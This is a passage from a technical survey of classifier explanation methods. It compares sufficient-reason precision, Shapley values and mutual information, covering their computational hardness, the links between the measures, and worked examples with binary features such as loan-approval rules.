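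The search guarantees precision, up to sampling error, but not a small set. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, note that for some classifiers with sufficient reasons of only two features on average, Anchors returns sets that grow in proportion to d. To see how a greedy search can go wrong, suppose the output is the XOR of two out of 196 fair bits. Each bit alone has precision 0.5, so a search that keeps one rule at a time and breaks ties at random adds about 65 irrelevant bits on average before it picks one of the two that matter. Keeping ten rules helps here, but not when the output is the XOR of a larger group of bits.

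### How hard is it to find a small set?

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, showed that no search method can avoid such failures entirely, unless P = NP. They studied classifiers with uniformly distributed binary features, written as Boolean circuits, which neural networks can imitate. They proved that, for any fixed delta in [0.5, 1), deciding whether a delta-sufficient set of at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete.

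In this class's name, NP reflects the difficulty of searching through possible sets, and PP reflects the difficulty of calculating one set's precision, which means counting outputs over exponentially many inputs. Counting is the lesser problem in practice because we can estimate precision by sampling. If we only need to distinguish precision of at least delta from precision below delta − 0.1, 220 random inputs give the right answer at least two thirds of the time, and more inputs quickly make errors rare.

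The search remains hard even with this allowance. To prove it, Wäldchen and colleagues start from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. They build a classifier that outputs 1 if either of two tests passes. The first test evaluates the formula, counting each variable as true only if all the features in its group are 1. The second test passes if every feature in a long extra list is 1. In the input x, all features are 1.

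A variable is true if we fix its group and almost certainly false if we leave the group hidden, because the hidden features are almost never all 1. When some assignment satisfies the formula, we can pass the first test with high probability by fixing the groups of the true variables. When none does, we have to fix nearly the whole extra list. That list can be much longer than all the groups together, so we could tell whether the formula has a solution from even a rough estimate of the smallest set's size.

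Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a precise feature set within a factor d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α above 0, where d is the number of features. Returning all d features explains nothing, yet that set is at most d times too large, so in the worst case a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee little better. Shapley values are easier to approximate, because sampling random orders of the features estimates them to within a fixed error for any network.

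Finding the smallest set is still hard when hidden features are set to fixed values. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) prove in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* that this task is NP-complete for ReLU networks, although checking a given set takes only one run of the network. They also extend the NP^PP-hardness result from binary features to continuous ones.

Even decision trees, which people often use because they are easy to read, have this problem. Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a smallest delta-sufficient set for a tree under the uniform distribution, for any fixed delta above 0. If delta is part of the input, the same is true even of finding a minimal set, one with no delta-sufficient proper subset. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) adds that approximating the smallest size is also hard. However, Arenas and colleagues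 give a fast algorithm for finding minimal sets in monotonic trees, and they solved some practical cases with SAT solvers, general-purpose programs for logical formulas.

All these proofs use the uniform distribution or fixed values, which makes them stronger, because a method that worked for every D would also have to work for the uniform distribution. Positive results are weaker when they rely on uniform inputs, since the algorithm may fail on real data.

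Blanc and colleagues have such a positive result. They measure a classifier's difficulty by its average certificate complexity, the size of the smallest sufficient reason averaged over all inputs. For the two-bit classifier above, this is 1.25, because the smallest sufficient reason has one feature for three of the inputs and two for (1,1). Their algorithm holds the features chosen so far at their values in x and repeatedly adds the feature that most stabilises the output against random changes in the rest. In effect, it follows one path through a decision tree that approximates the classifier, without building the whole tree. It then checks the precision of the resulting set by sampling.

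For most inputs, the algorithm finds a set with the required precision whose size is at most polynomial in the average certificate complexity, the inverse of the permitted error and the inverse of the permitted failure rate. This bound does not depend on d. The result is consistent with the hardness results because the algorithm may fail on some inputs, and because the bound is relative to the classifier's average certificate complexity rather than the size of the best set for x.

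For images, a polynomial bound is too weak. If an average photograph needed 20 of its 196 patches, even a quadratic bound would allow 400, more than the photograph contains. The true number is probably much higher than 20, since a sufficient reason must guarantee the prediction under every possible change to the hidden patches. The uniform distribution is also a problem. A uniformly random image is static, so a guarantee for most inputs could fail on every photograph. Blanc and colleagues say that parts of their approach extend to other distributions, but sampling correlated pixels would still require a conditional distribution.

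### Networks that output their own sufficient sets

Bassan and colleagues avoid the search by training the network to produce the set. Their network has a second output that gives each feature a number between 0 and 1, and S contains the features whose number is at least 0.5. During training, each input goes through the network twice, the second time with the features outside S replaced. Training minimises the sum of three terms: the ordinary prediction error, the error in reproducing the first prediction on the second pass, and a penalty on the size of S.

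The replacement values determine what kind of sufficiency the network learns. They can be fixed, random, or chosen by an adversary that makes small changes to the hidden features to alter the prediction. The table gives results for the adversarial version, in which each hidden pixel could change by at most 0.12. Like Anchors, SIS and gradient search look for sets after training.

| Method | Handwritten digits: pixels in S | Digits: class kept | ImageNet photographs: pixels in S | Photographs: class kept |
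|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0% | 97.5% | 20.3% | 88.9% |
| SIS | 2.4% | 98.1% | 0.15% | 77.3% |
| Gradient search | 40.4% | 97.6% | 79.0% | 90.9% |
| Self-explaining network | 1.4% | 99.3% | 0.46% | 80.9% |

The self-explaining network needs well under a millisecond per photograph, while the other methods take between two and four and a half minutes, but its accuracy on photographs fell by 4.7%. Changes of up to 0.12 leave the hidden part of a photograph easy to recognise, so the small sets are less impressive than they look. A network that resists such changes could keep its prediction even if S were empty.

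Random replacement is a better test of sufficiency. On the digits, the network selected 0.65% of the pixels, about five out of 784, and kept its prediction for 99.1% of images when the other pixels were uniformly random. Five pixels are too few to show a digit's shape. The network may have learned a code like L2X's, since the same network selects the pixels and then classifies the image from them. The sets would still be sufficient for this network, but we might learn little from them about how it classifies a complete image.

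On film reviews, the version with random replacement preserved 95.7% of predictions but kept 49.7% of the words, which is too many for a concise explanation. Anchors kept 1.1% of the words and preserved 89.1% of predictions, though it timed out on a fifth of the reviews. In a test on digits, Bassan and colleagues found that when the size penalty is close to zero, S stays at about half of the features because of the network's random starting weights. The same effect may partly explain why random replacement kept about half of the words in the reviews.

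These sets also explain only networks trained in this way, so an auditor examining a bank's existing model would still need to search for a precise feature set.

### Linear models and linear explanations

Linear classifiers are the main case in which we can find nearly the best set for a single input x. Subercaseaux and colleagues score each feature by the size of its weight, counted as positive if the feature's value in x supports the output and negative if it opposes it. They prove that under the uniform distribution, the k features with the highest scores have the greatest precision of any k features, and precision never falls as we add features in this order.

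One of the paper's examples has weights 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1, a threshold of 5, and the input (1,0,0,1,1), which gets output 1. The features' scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1. If we add features from the highest score down, precision rises from 1/4 with none known to 1/2 with the first feature, 7/8 with the first and third, and 1 with the first, third and fourth. The smallest set with precision at least delta is the one where this sequence first reaches delta, and a binary search finds it in about log2(d) steps for d features.

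Computing each precision exactly is still intractable, so the algorithm estimates it by sampling. Sampling errors matter only if the true precision is extremely close to the threshold, and the algorithm makes this unlikely by picking a random threshold within ε of delta. The argument for allowing this is that a bank customer won't care whether an explanation holds for 95% or 94.9997% of similar applicants. The running time is polynomial but large. With 500 features, ε = 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives over 100 million samples per step.

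The ordering argument fails if some features are more likely than others to be 1, even if all are independent, and Subercaseaux and colleagues leave that case open. But they prove that for linear models with independent features, a set is minimal if no single feature can be removed from it. Removing features one at a time therefore always ends at a minimal set for these models, unlike in the three-bit example.

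Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) use linear explanations for arbitrary classifiers. Each explanation gives nonzero weights to at most k features, and the weighted sum must equal f(x) exactly. In one of their examples, a model sets a loan applicant's interest rate at 8%. The explanation attributes −3 percentage points to a low debt ratio and +11 to a short credit history, whereas a feature set could only name those two features. In place of precision, they measure how closely f(z) matches f(x) on inputs z with the same weighted sum as x. Optimising this measure is NP^PP-hard for neural networks, so replacing feature sets with weighted sums doesn't make the problem easier.

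They get around this by minimising the fidelity error, the average squared difference between the weighted sum and the classifier's output on inputs near x. To generate these inputs, they flip each binary feature of x independently, with a probability that depends on a parameter σ. The error on inputs that share x's weighted sum is at most the fidelity error divided by the probability of drawing such an input. That probability is at least the chance that none of the k features flips, which gives the bound

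error at x ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error.

With k = 5 and σ = 0 (the uniform distribution), the factor is 32, so a fidelity error of 0.05 guarantees nothing. With σ = 2, each feature flips about 12% of the time and the factor is 1.9. This guarantee applies to every input, unlike that of Blanc and colleagues, but it covers only a neighbourhood of x in which features vary independently.

### Average precision is easier

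Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, found that much of the difficulty disappears if we look for one set of features with high average precision over all inputs. For the two-bit classifier, average precision is 0.625 when neither feature is known, 0.75 when X1 is known and 1 when both are known. It rises with each added feature, even though precision at (1,0) falls from 0.75 to 0.5 when we learn X1.

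Average precision never falls when we add a feature to S, whatever D is. For two classes, we can see why by writing p for p_S(x). A random input that agrees with x on S is in class 1 with probability p. If we know only the features in S, x is also in class 1 with probability p, so the two inputs are in the same class with probability p² + (1 − p)². Learning another feature splits p into several values whose average is still p. Because p² + (1 − p)² curves upwards as a function of p, its average over those values is at least its value at p.

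Removing features one at a time always ends at a minimal set. Each step needs the average precision, which we can compute in polynomial time for decision trees with independent features. For neural networks, Bassan and colleagues assume an empirical distribution, so we can compute it by running the network once on each row of the dataset and counting matching outputs among rows that have the same values for the features in S. Finding a minimal set for a single input is still NP-hard under this distribution.

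The empirical distribution makes the calculation easy but can make the answer meaningless. If every row has a different value in some column, that column alone has an average precision of 1 even if the network ignores it. Sundararajan and Najmi's estimates failed on the diabetes data for the same reason. The result is useful mainly for features with few possible values and datasets with many matching rows.

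Finding the smallest set is still hard, but Bassan and colleagues prove that, for a fixed dataset, a greedy search finds a set within a constant factor of the smallest size if the features are independent. Independence matters because the proof requires each feature to add at least as much when we already know more of the others. In the two-bit example, the first feature adds 0.125 and the second adds 0.25. A copy such as X3 breaks this condition because it adds something on its own but nothing once we know X1. The guarantee also weakens when features matter mainly in combination, as with XOR. For a single input, no such guarantee is possible unless P = NP, even with a dataset of one row.

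A set with high average precision can also fail to explain a particular decision. In the two-bit example, {1} meets an average precision threshold of 0.75, but its precision at (1,0) is only 0.5. Some classifiers with 20 features have on the order of 100,000 minimal sets, so two auditors who remove features in different orders could report different explanations of the same network.

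## How are the three measures related mathematically?

Given the conditional class probability p_S(x) for every feature subset S and input x, one can calculate all three measures without running the classifier again. The relationships below hold for a binary classifier f and conditional Shapley values. They hold for marginal Shapley values only if the features are independent, and they generally don't hold for baseline Shapley values.

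### Shapley values as gains in precision

If f(x) = 1, the precision of S at x, p_S(x), equals the value function v(S) for conditional Shapley values. When revealing feature i raises v, it raises precision by the same amount. In the three-bit example, X1's Shapley value of 0.208 at (1,1,1) means that revealing X1 raises precision by an average of 20.8 percentage points over all orders in which the features can be revealed.

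If f(x) = 0, precision is 1 − p_S(x), so every Shapley value changes sign when we measure it in precision. The average gain in precision can also be negative. At (1,0,1), where the output is 0, the gains are −0.092 for X1, 0.408 for X2 and −0.067 for X3. Learning that X1 or X3 is 1 makes output 1 more likely, which lowers precision. The three gains add up to 0.25, the rise in precision from 0.75 when no features are known to 1 when all are known.

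A search for a delta-sufficient set and a Shapley calculation at x therefore start from the same 2^d numbers.

With more than two classes, the link depends on how we turn classes into numbers. Some papers number the classes and define v(S) as the expected class number. An even mix of classes 0 and 2 then has the same value as certainty about class 1, and renumbering the classes changes the scores. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (*Towards trustable SHAP scores*, 2024) instead use a similarity predicate, which is 1 if an input gets the same class as x and 0 otherwise. Its expected value given x_S is the precision of S at x. They argue that the known faults of exact Shapley scores come from the value function, not from Shapley's rule. But with two classes, switching to the similarity predicate affects only the signs of the scores, so it can't correct a score whose size is misleading.

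*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) defines a stricter function, which is 1 if S is a sufficient reason for f(x) and 0 otherwise. When every input is possible, this function rounds precision down to 0 unless it is exactly 1. If we use it as the value function at (1,1,1), X1 and X2 get 0.5 each and X3 gets 0. The rounding removes the credit for the unused feature, but it also gives {2,3}, with precision 0.9, the same value, 0, as the empty set, with precision 0.25.

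### Average precision as explained variance

As we saw in the last section, two inputs that agree on a fixed S get the same class with probability p² + (1 − p)², where p is their shared value of p_S. This equals 1 − 2p(1 − p), so averaging over inputs gives

average precision = 1 − 2E[ p_S (1 − p_S) ],

where E denotes the average over inputs drawn from D. Now let m be the overall rate of class 1. Whatever S is, the average of p_S is m, so E[p_S (1 − p_S)] equals m(1 − m) minus the variance of p_S. Therefore

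average precision = 1 − 2m(1 − m) + 2 Var(p_S).

The variance of the classifier's output is m(1 − m), and Var(p_S) is the part of it that S explains. Var(p_S) is zero when S carries no information about the output, because p_S is then always m, and it equals the full variance when S determines the output, because p_S then equals f. Average precision is an increasing linear function of Var(p_S), so the two always rank feature sets in the same order.

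In the three-bit example, m = 0.25 and the output has variance 0.1875. The table also gives the mutual information, for comparison.

| Known features S | Var(p_S) | Average precision | I(f; X_S) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.625 | 0 |
| {1} | 0.0625 | 0.75 | 0.311 |
| {2} | 0.0625 | 0.75 | 0.311 |
| {3} | 0.04 | 0.705 | 0.172 |
| {1,2} | 0.1875 | 1 | 0.811 |
| {1,3} | 0.0625 | 0.75 | 0.311 |
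| {2,3} | 0.1425 | 0.91 | 0.577 |
| {1,2,3} | 0.1875 | 1 | 0.811 |

The set {2,3} explains 76% of the variance, so its average precision is 76% of the way from 0.625 to 1.

The Shapley formula can also divide average precision among the features, giving 0.121 for X1, 0.201 for X2 and 0.053 for X3. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) studies a closely related score, whose value function is minus the average squared difference between f and its conditional average given x_S. When f outputs 0 or 1, this equals −E[p_S (1 − p_S)], so the scores are exactly half the Shapley values of average precision. They are never negative, and a feature scores zero only if adding it never changes the conditional average, whichever other features are already known.

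If we estimate the squared difference by averaging B draws from the conditional distribution and then squaring the error, sampling noise inflates the result. Gnasso removes this bias by splitting the draws into two halves, computing an error from each and multiplying the two errors. Average precision avoids the problem because we only need to draw one matching input y for each x and count how often f(x) = f(y). Both methods still need draws from the conditional distribution.

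Gnasso also derives confidence intervals. In simulations with five features and 500 data points, his 95% intervals contained the true score 91% to 96% of the time. This coverage is good, but the model was linear and he estimated the conditional distribution with a method that suited the simulated data.

### Shapley values of mutual information

Shapley values can also divide up mutual information. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduced SAGE, a measure of global feature importance. Its value function v(S) is the reduction in a model's average loss when we reveal the features in S. To get a prediction from x_S alone, SAGE averages the model's output over the conditional distribution of the remaining features given x_S.

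Suppose the loss is cross-entropy, the surprise −log2 of the probability that the model gives to the actual label Y. Suppose also that the model is optimal, meaning that it outputs the true probability of each label given x. Averaging its outputs then gives the true probability given x_S. The average loss is H(Y) with no features and H(Y | X_S) with the features in S, so

v(S) = H(Y) − H(Y | X_S) = I(Y; X_S).

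Adding feature i to S raises v by the conditional mutual information I(Y; X_i | X_S). A feature's SAGE value is therefore a weighted average of the information it adds to each set of other features.

The model doesn't need to be accurate for this if we take Y to be the classifier's own output, since a classifier always predicts its own output perfectly. In the three-bit example, X1 carries 0.311 bits alone, adds 0.5 bits to X2 and 0.140 bits to X3, and adds 0.234 bits to both together. The Shapley formula gives equal weight to each size of S, so we average the two middle figures first:

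(0.311 + 0.320 + 0.234) / 3 = 0.289 bits.

The same calculation gives 0.421 bits for X2 and 0.101 bits for X3. The three values add up to the 0.811 bits of entropy in the output.

If Y is the true label and the model isn't optimal, v(S) measures how much the features help this model, which can differ from the information they carry. If a classifier outputs only 0 or 1, a single error makes its cross-entropy loss infinite, because it gives the correct label a probability of zero. SAGE values for the true label therefore require a model that outputs probabilities.

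In their experiments, Covert and colleagues drew missing features from the marginal distribution, and they acknowledge that this breaks the link to mutual information. In the three-bit example, this sampling would reduce v({2,3}) from 0.577 to 0.311 bits, because X3 would no longer be used as evidence about X1. The SAGE values would become 0.406, 0.406 and 0.

Covert and colleagues also derive the version with squared loss, in which v(S) is explained variance. For a classifier's own output, the resulting Shapley values are again half those of average precision. Dividing up mutual information therefore differs from dividing up average precision only in the choice of loss. Covert and colleagues point out that earlier research on the sensitivity of functions to their inputs had used Shapley values of explained variance in the same way.

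### Bounds between average precision and information

Average precision and mutual information also limit each other. The entropy of the output given x_S is h(p_S(x)), where h(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. Since h(p) = h(1 − p), this is also h of the precision of S at x. The function h curves downwards, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at most h of the average precision. Therefore

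I(f; X_S) ≥ H(f) − h(average precision).

Wäldchen and colleagues proved this bound for the true class, and for features that a selector chooses separately for each input.

For a bound in the other direction, we use the fact that 4p(1 − p) is at most h(p) in bits, with equality when p is 0, 1/2 or 1. Averaging both sides over inputs shows that 1 − average precision is at most half the conditional entropy H(f | X_S). This gives

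I(f; X_S) ≤ H(f) − 2(1 − average precision).

The set {2,3} has an average precision of 0.91. The lower bound on its mutual information is 0.811 − h(0.91) = 0.375 bits, and the upper bound is 0.811 − 0.18 = 0.631 bits. The true value is 0.577 bits. For {1}, the upper bound equals the true value of 0.311 bits because p_S is always 0 or 1/2.

The lower bound is much looser. It is positive only if average precision exceeds the frequency of the more common class, which is 0.75 here, so it is uninformative for {1}. For a fixed S, we can improve the bound by replacing h(average precision) with h(r), where r solves r² + (1 − r)² = average precision. This works because h also curves downwards as a function of p² + (1 − p)². For {2,3}, this raises the lower bound from 0.375 to 0.537 bits.

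The improvement fails for a selector because a selector can give every input a feature with a precision of exactly 0.91. The remaining entropy is then h(0.91) on every input, so the bound of Wäldchen and colleagues is exact.

Because the bounds leave a gap, the two measures can rank feature sets differently. Suppose one set makes the class certain for 80% of inputs and leaves both classes equally likely for the rest, while another leaves a 5% chance of the less likely class on every input. The first set has lower average precision (0.9 against 0.905) but also leaves less entropy (0.2 bits against 0.286), because entropy penalises small doubts more heavily than squared error does.

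### The information in one observed value

Learning that X1 = 1 raises the entropy of the three-bit classifier's output from 0.811 bits to 1 bit. If we measure information as a drop in entropy, this observation provides 0.811 − 1 = −0.189 bits. Learning that X1 = 0 provides all 0.811 bits. The mutual information of 0.311 bits is the average of the two, and only this average is guaranteed not to be negative.

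Learning something true and relevant can make us less sure of an outcome. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A friend secretly picks either a fair coin or one that lands heads 99% of the time, and tosses it. If the friend tells us it was the fair coin, we are less sure of the result than before.

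The drop in entropy is one way to score a single observation. Another is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the new class probabilities to the old ones, which measures how far the observation moved them. A third is the drop in surprise at the actual output, which equals log2 of the ratio of the precision of S at x to the overall frequency of x's class. The table compares the three scores for learning X1.

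| Inputs | Share of inputs | Drop in entropy (bits) | Divergence (bits) | Drop in surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 0 | 50% | 0.811 | 0.415 | 0.415 |
| X1 = 1, output 0 | 25% | −0.189 | 0.208 | −0.585 |
| X1 = 1, output 1 | 25% | −0.189 | 0.208 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.311 |

All three scores average to the mutual information, but at (1,1,1) they give the information in X1 = 1 as −0.189, 0.208 and 1 bit. A claim about how much information a feature carries for one prediction is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the score.

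In their lower bound, Wäldchen and colleagues use the notation for mutual information, but they define it as the drop in class entropy when we learn that an input contains one particular set of values. For X1 = 1 in the example, this drop is −0.189 bits. Their bound applies to the average of this drop over inputs, where the selector chooses features for each input.

If the selector always picks the same S, this average is ordinary mutual information. Otherwise it can be larger, smaller or even negative. For example, the ideal one-feature selector from the section on mutual information averages 0.561 bits instead of 0.311. For a negative case, suppose two independent bits are each 1 with probability 0.3 and the output is 1 only if both are. A selector that reveals one bit, and picks a 1 whenever either bit is 1, averages −0.013 bits.

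### Shapley values built on entropy

We can also compute Shapley values at a single input by using a score for one observation as the value function. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023) compare several such value functions in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*. The one based on divergence and the one based on cross-entropy always give identical Shapley values. If the classifier outputs a definite class, these are also the Shapley values of log2 of precision. The table gives the results at (1,1,1).

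| Value function | X1 | X2 | X3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.208 | 0.408 | 0.133 | 0.75 |
| Log2 of precision (bits) | 0.576 | 1 | 0.424 | 2 |
| Minus the entropy given x_S (bits) | 0.259 | 0.524 | 0.028 | 0.811 |

If we average the scores in the second row over all inputs, we get the SAGE values. Covert and colleagues found that averaging separate explanations took 100 to 10,000 times as many model runs as estimating SAGE values directly.

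X3 scores near zero in the entropy row because two effects nearly cancel. Revealing X3 first raises entropy by 0.181 bits, but revealing it just after X2 lowers entropy by 0.531 bits. A feature can therefore score near zero and still carry information about the output.

Watson and colleagues give a more reliable test for their value functions. They prove that adding feature i to S leaves these functions unchanged at every input exactly when the output is independent of feature i given the features in S. With two classes, the same is true of p_S, and hence of precision. Average precision and mutual information also stay the same under exactly this condition. A feature that adds nothing to a given set by one measure therefore adds nothing by the others, though the measures can differ in how much they credit a feature that does add something.

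The entropy given x_S is difficult to compute because it requires the class probabilities for every subset. In their experiments, Watson and colleagues instead used the model's uncertainty with all features known, averaged over possible values of the missing ones. This leaves out the uncertainty that comes from not knowing those features. For a classifier that always outputs a definite class, the value function is zero for every S, and so is every score. For models that output probabilities, the scores show which features make the model unsure. When Watson and colleagues added noise to one feature in the test data of four datasets, the scores identified that feature as the source of the extra uncertainty.

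Koenen and colleagues extend this approach to models with several outputs, such as a forecast of the temperature at noon and at 1 p.m. If a feature affects only how closely the two temperatures move together, explaining each output separately would give it a score of zero. They therefore define Shapley values for the uncertainty of each output alone, of each output given the earlier ones, and of all outputs jointly. A feature's scores for each output given the earlier ones add up to its joint score. With only one output, all three types of score are the same.

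Basu's earlier *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (2020) also used measures of uncertainty and spread as value functions for single inputs. When explaining a model's loss, Basu treats the true label as a player alongside the features. This method can therefore attribute part of the loss from a bad prediction to an unusual label, whereas SAGE divides all the credit among the features.

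### What each measure discards

Precision at x is a single number, p_S(x), for one feature set S and one input x. It doesn't show which features in S are responsible for that number. For example, at the input (1,1,1), the set {1,2,3} has precision 1 even though X3 is unnecessary.

For a given S, average precision and mutual information summarise p_S over all inputs and so discard the differences between inputs. The 0.91 for {2,3} combines a precision of 1 for half the inputs, 0.9 for another 45% and only 0.1 for the remaining 5%. Wäldchen and colleagues show that, by Markov's inequality, precision is at least 1 − δ for a share of inputs no smaller than 1 − (1 − average precision)/δ. With an average of 0.91 and δ = 0.2, this guarantees a precision of at least 0.8 for at least 55% of inputs, while the true share is 95%. Both averages also stay the same if we swap the two classes, so they don't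 show which class a feature favours.

Shapley values reduce 2^d numbers, one for each subset of the d features, to d numbers, and so discard most of the detail about how features combine. For example, take three independent fair bits and two classifiers, one that outputs 1 if at least two bits are 1 and another that outputs 1 if the number of 1s is odd. For both classifiers, every bit has a Shapley value of 0.167 at (1,1,1) and a SAGE value of a third of a bit. But any two bits have precision 1 at (1,1,1) for the first classifier and only 0.5 for the second, because two bits carry no information about the second classifier's output.

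Scoring sets of features as well as single ones is one way to keep this detail. *Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (Kroupa, Vannucci and Votroubek, 2022) studies methods that divide mutual information among all sets, crediting each with what it adds beyond its own subsets. When the output is the XOR of two fair bits, the pair gets the whole bit of information and neither feature gets any alone. The amount of computation grows extremely fast with the number of features, because the sets become the players and the calculation covers combinations of sets. There are 7,581 allowed combinations with five features and over 7.8 million with six.

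A single score per feature loses more information on some datasets than on others. Covert and colleagues drew random feature subsets, retrained a model on each, and compared its performance with the sum of the SAGE values of the features in the subset. The correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99 on four tabular datasets with 12 to 50 features, but only 0.49 on handwritten digits with 784 pixels. The correlation on digits may be lower partly because missing pixels were drawn from the marginal distribution, but neighbouring pixels also repeat much of the same information, so the value of a set of pixels is rarely close to the sum of their individual values.

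## When do the three measures disagree, and what follows?

Suppose a bank approves a loan only if the applicant has enough income (X1 = 1) and no missed payments (X2 = 1). If the features are independent fair bits, this is the two-bit classifier from the section on precision. An applicant at x = (1,0) has enough income but has missed payments, so the classifier outputs 0 (refusal). The probability of refusal is 0.75 if we know neither feature, 0.5 if we know only the income, and 1 if we know about the missed payments.

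The Shapley value of X1 for the probability of refusal is −0.125, because revealing X1 first lowers the probability by 0.25 and revealing it after X2 changes nothing. The Shapley value of X2 is 0.375, the average of the increases from revealing it first (0.25) and after X1 (0.5). Averaged over all applicants, each feature alone has 0.311 bits of mutual information with the output. The set {2} has precision 1, so the missed payments alone are a sufficient reason for the refusal, and X1 belongs to no minimal sufficient reason.

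All three results are correct, but they fit different questions. Shapley values suit an applicant who asks what counted for and against them, and here their income counted in their favour. Mutual information suits a regulator who wants to know which column is most informative about the bank's decisions in general. Precision suits someone who wants the facts that determine the decision in this case.

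Each answer also omits something the applicant might need. The sufficient reason {2} leaves out the income, yet clearing the missed payments would lead to approval only because the income is high enough. The Shapley values don't show that the missed payments alone guarantee rejection, since the values would be the same if {1} had precision 0.4 and {2} had precision 0.9.

### Credit for features that no sufficient reason needs

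In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call a feature irrelevant at x if no minimal sufficient reason for f(x) contains it, and they argue that an irrelevant feature should get a score of zero. By this standard, X1's score of −0.125 is a mistake. They also prove that for any number of features, four or more, some classifier gives an irrelevant feature the largest absolute Shapley value.

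In one example, a classifier takes four independent fair bits and outputs 1 if feature 4 is 1 and exactly two of the first three features are 1, and 0 otherwise. At x = (1,1,1,1), the output is 0 because the first three features are all 1. Fixing those three at 1 guarantees an output of 0, whatever feature 4 is. If any one of them can vary, the output can become 1, so {1,2,3} is the only minimal sufficient reason and feature 4 is irrelevant.

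| How many of features 1 to 3 we know | Probability of class 1, feature 4 hidden | Probability of class 1, feature 4 known | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1875 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random order, feature 4 is equally likely to come after none, one, two or three of the others, so its Shapley value is the average of the last column, 0.172. All four values must add up to 0 − 0.1875, so each of the other three is −0.120. Feature 4 therefore ranks first, even though it is irrelevant. It also has the highest mutual information, 0.219 bits against 0.019 for each of the others, so Shapley values aren't the only measure that disagrees with sufficiency here.

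*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* points out that every nonzero contribution to a feature's Shapley value arises while the output is still uncertain, because once the known features guarantee the output, revealing another one changes nothing. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, consider misleading rankings dangerous in fields such as medical diagnosis, where they could affect patients.

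One reply is that feature 4 = 1 is evidence for class 1, since it doubles the probability from 0.1875 to 0.375. Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate this and answer that nobody needs to change feature 4 to change the output, or to fix it to keep the output. That is true, but changing one of the other features changes the output only because feature 4 is 1. At (1,1,1,0), no change to the first three features would affect the output. Income plays the same role in the loan example.

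So the result refutes Shapley values only if membership in a sufficient reason is the right standard for importance. The null player axiom requires a Shapley value of zero for a feature that never changes the value function v, which is a different condition from belonging to no sufficient reason. The criticism remains contentious, and NeurIPS 2023 rejected the paper.

The paper also does not establish how often an irrelevant feature gets the largest value. It gives a very large lower bound on the number of classifiers that give any credit to an irrelevant feature, but as the number of features grows, that bound shrinks toward zero as a share of all classifiers. This weaker fault must be common, though, since even the two-feature loan rule has it.

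### Changing the value function

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example where Shapley values are harder to defend. A model with two fair bits as inputs outputs 1 whenever X1 = 1. When X1 = 0, it outputs −0.5 if X2 = 0 and 1.5 if X2 = 1. At (1,1), X1 alone fixes the output, yet its Shapley value is 0, while X2 gets 0.25. Revealing X1 first raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, but revealing it after X2 lowers the average from 1.25 to 1, and the two effects cancel. The same can happen in models whose output changes smoothly, so the jumps in this example are not the cause.

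This fault comes from defining v(S) as an average of numbers. If v(S) is instead the precision of S, the probability that the output equals 1, then X1 gets 0.5 and X2 gets 0. With two classes, however, switching to precision changes at most the signs of the Shapley values, so feature 4 would still come first in the four-bit example.

Létoffé and colleagues propose corrected scores that use the strict value function from the last section, which is 1 for sufficient reasons and 0 for all other sets. A feature's score is then the share of random orders in which revealing it completes a sufficient reason. In the four-bit example, the first three features score 1/3 each and feature 4 scores 0. *The Explanation Game* (2025) compares this to the way game theorists have measured voters' power since the 1950s. Adding features never lowers this value function, so positive and negative contributions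 can't cancel, and a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

The correction can shift credit away from a dominant feature. In the earlier example with 1,000 binary features, the first feature has weight 1,000 and alone makes the output almost certain. Ordinary Shapley values give it nearly all the credit. The corrected scores give it 0.75, because it completes a sufficient reason only if at least 250 other features come before it in a random ordering. The other 999 features share the remaining 0.25, although they hardly matter under the uniform distribution.

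The corrected scores can also be harder to compute. For one class of Boolean circuits, computing ordinary Shapley values takes polynomial time under the uniform distribution, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* concludes that, unless P = NP, no score that is zero for all irrelevant features and only those can be computed in polynomial time for these circuits.

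The program nuSHAP approximates the corrected scores by sampling random orders of the features. For complex models, it counts S as sufficient if all sampled inputs that agree with x on S get the same class. Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, scoring the overlap between the top five features from 0 to 1. Average overlap ranged from 0 for a network that classifies handwritten digits to 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises. They report essentially no correlation between the rankings, which fits the result for digits but not the one for irises. We also can't infer from low overlap which ranking is better.

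As with average precision, unique values in the sample can result in credit for a column that the model ignores. The corrected scores were meant to remove this kind of fault.

### Suppressor variables

The measures also disagree about suppressor variables, which help a classifier cancel out noise but have no link to the label. Let the label Y and some noise N be independent fair bits, and let the features be X1 = Y + N and the suppressor X2 = N. The best classifier outputs 1 when X1 exceeds X2, and its output always matches the label. X2 alone has zero mutual information with the label or the output, but without it we can't tell what Y is when X1 = 1, and accuracy falls from 100% to 75%.

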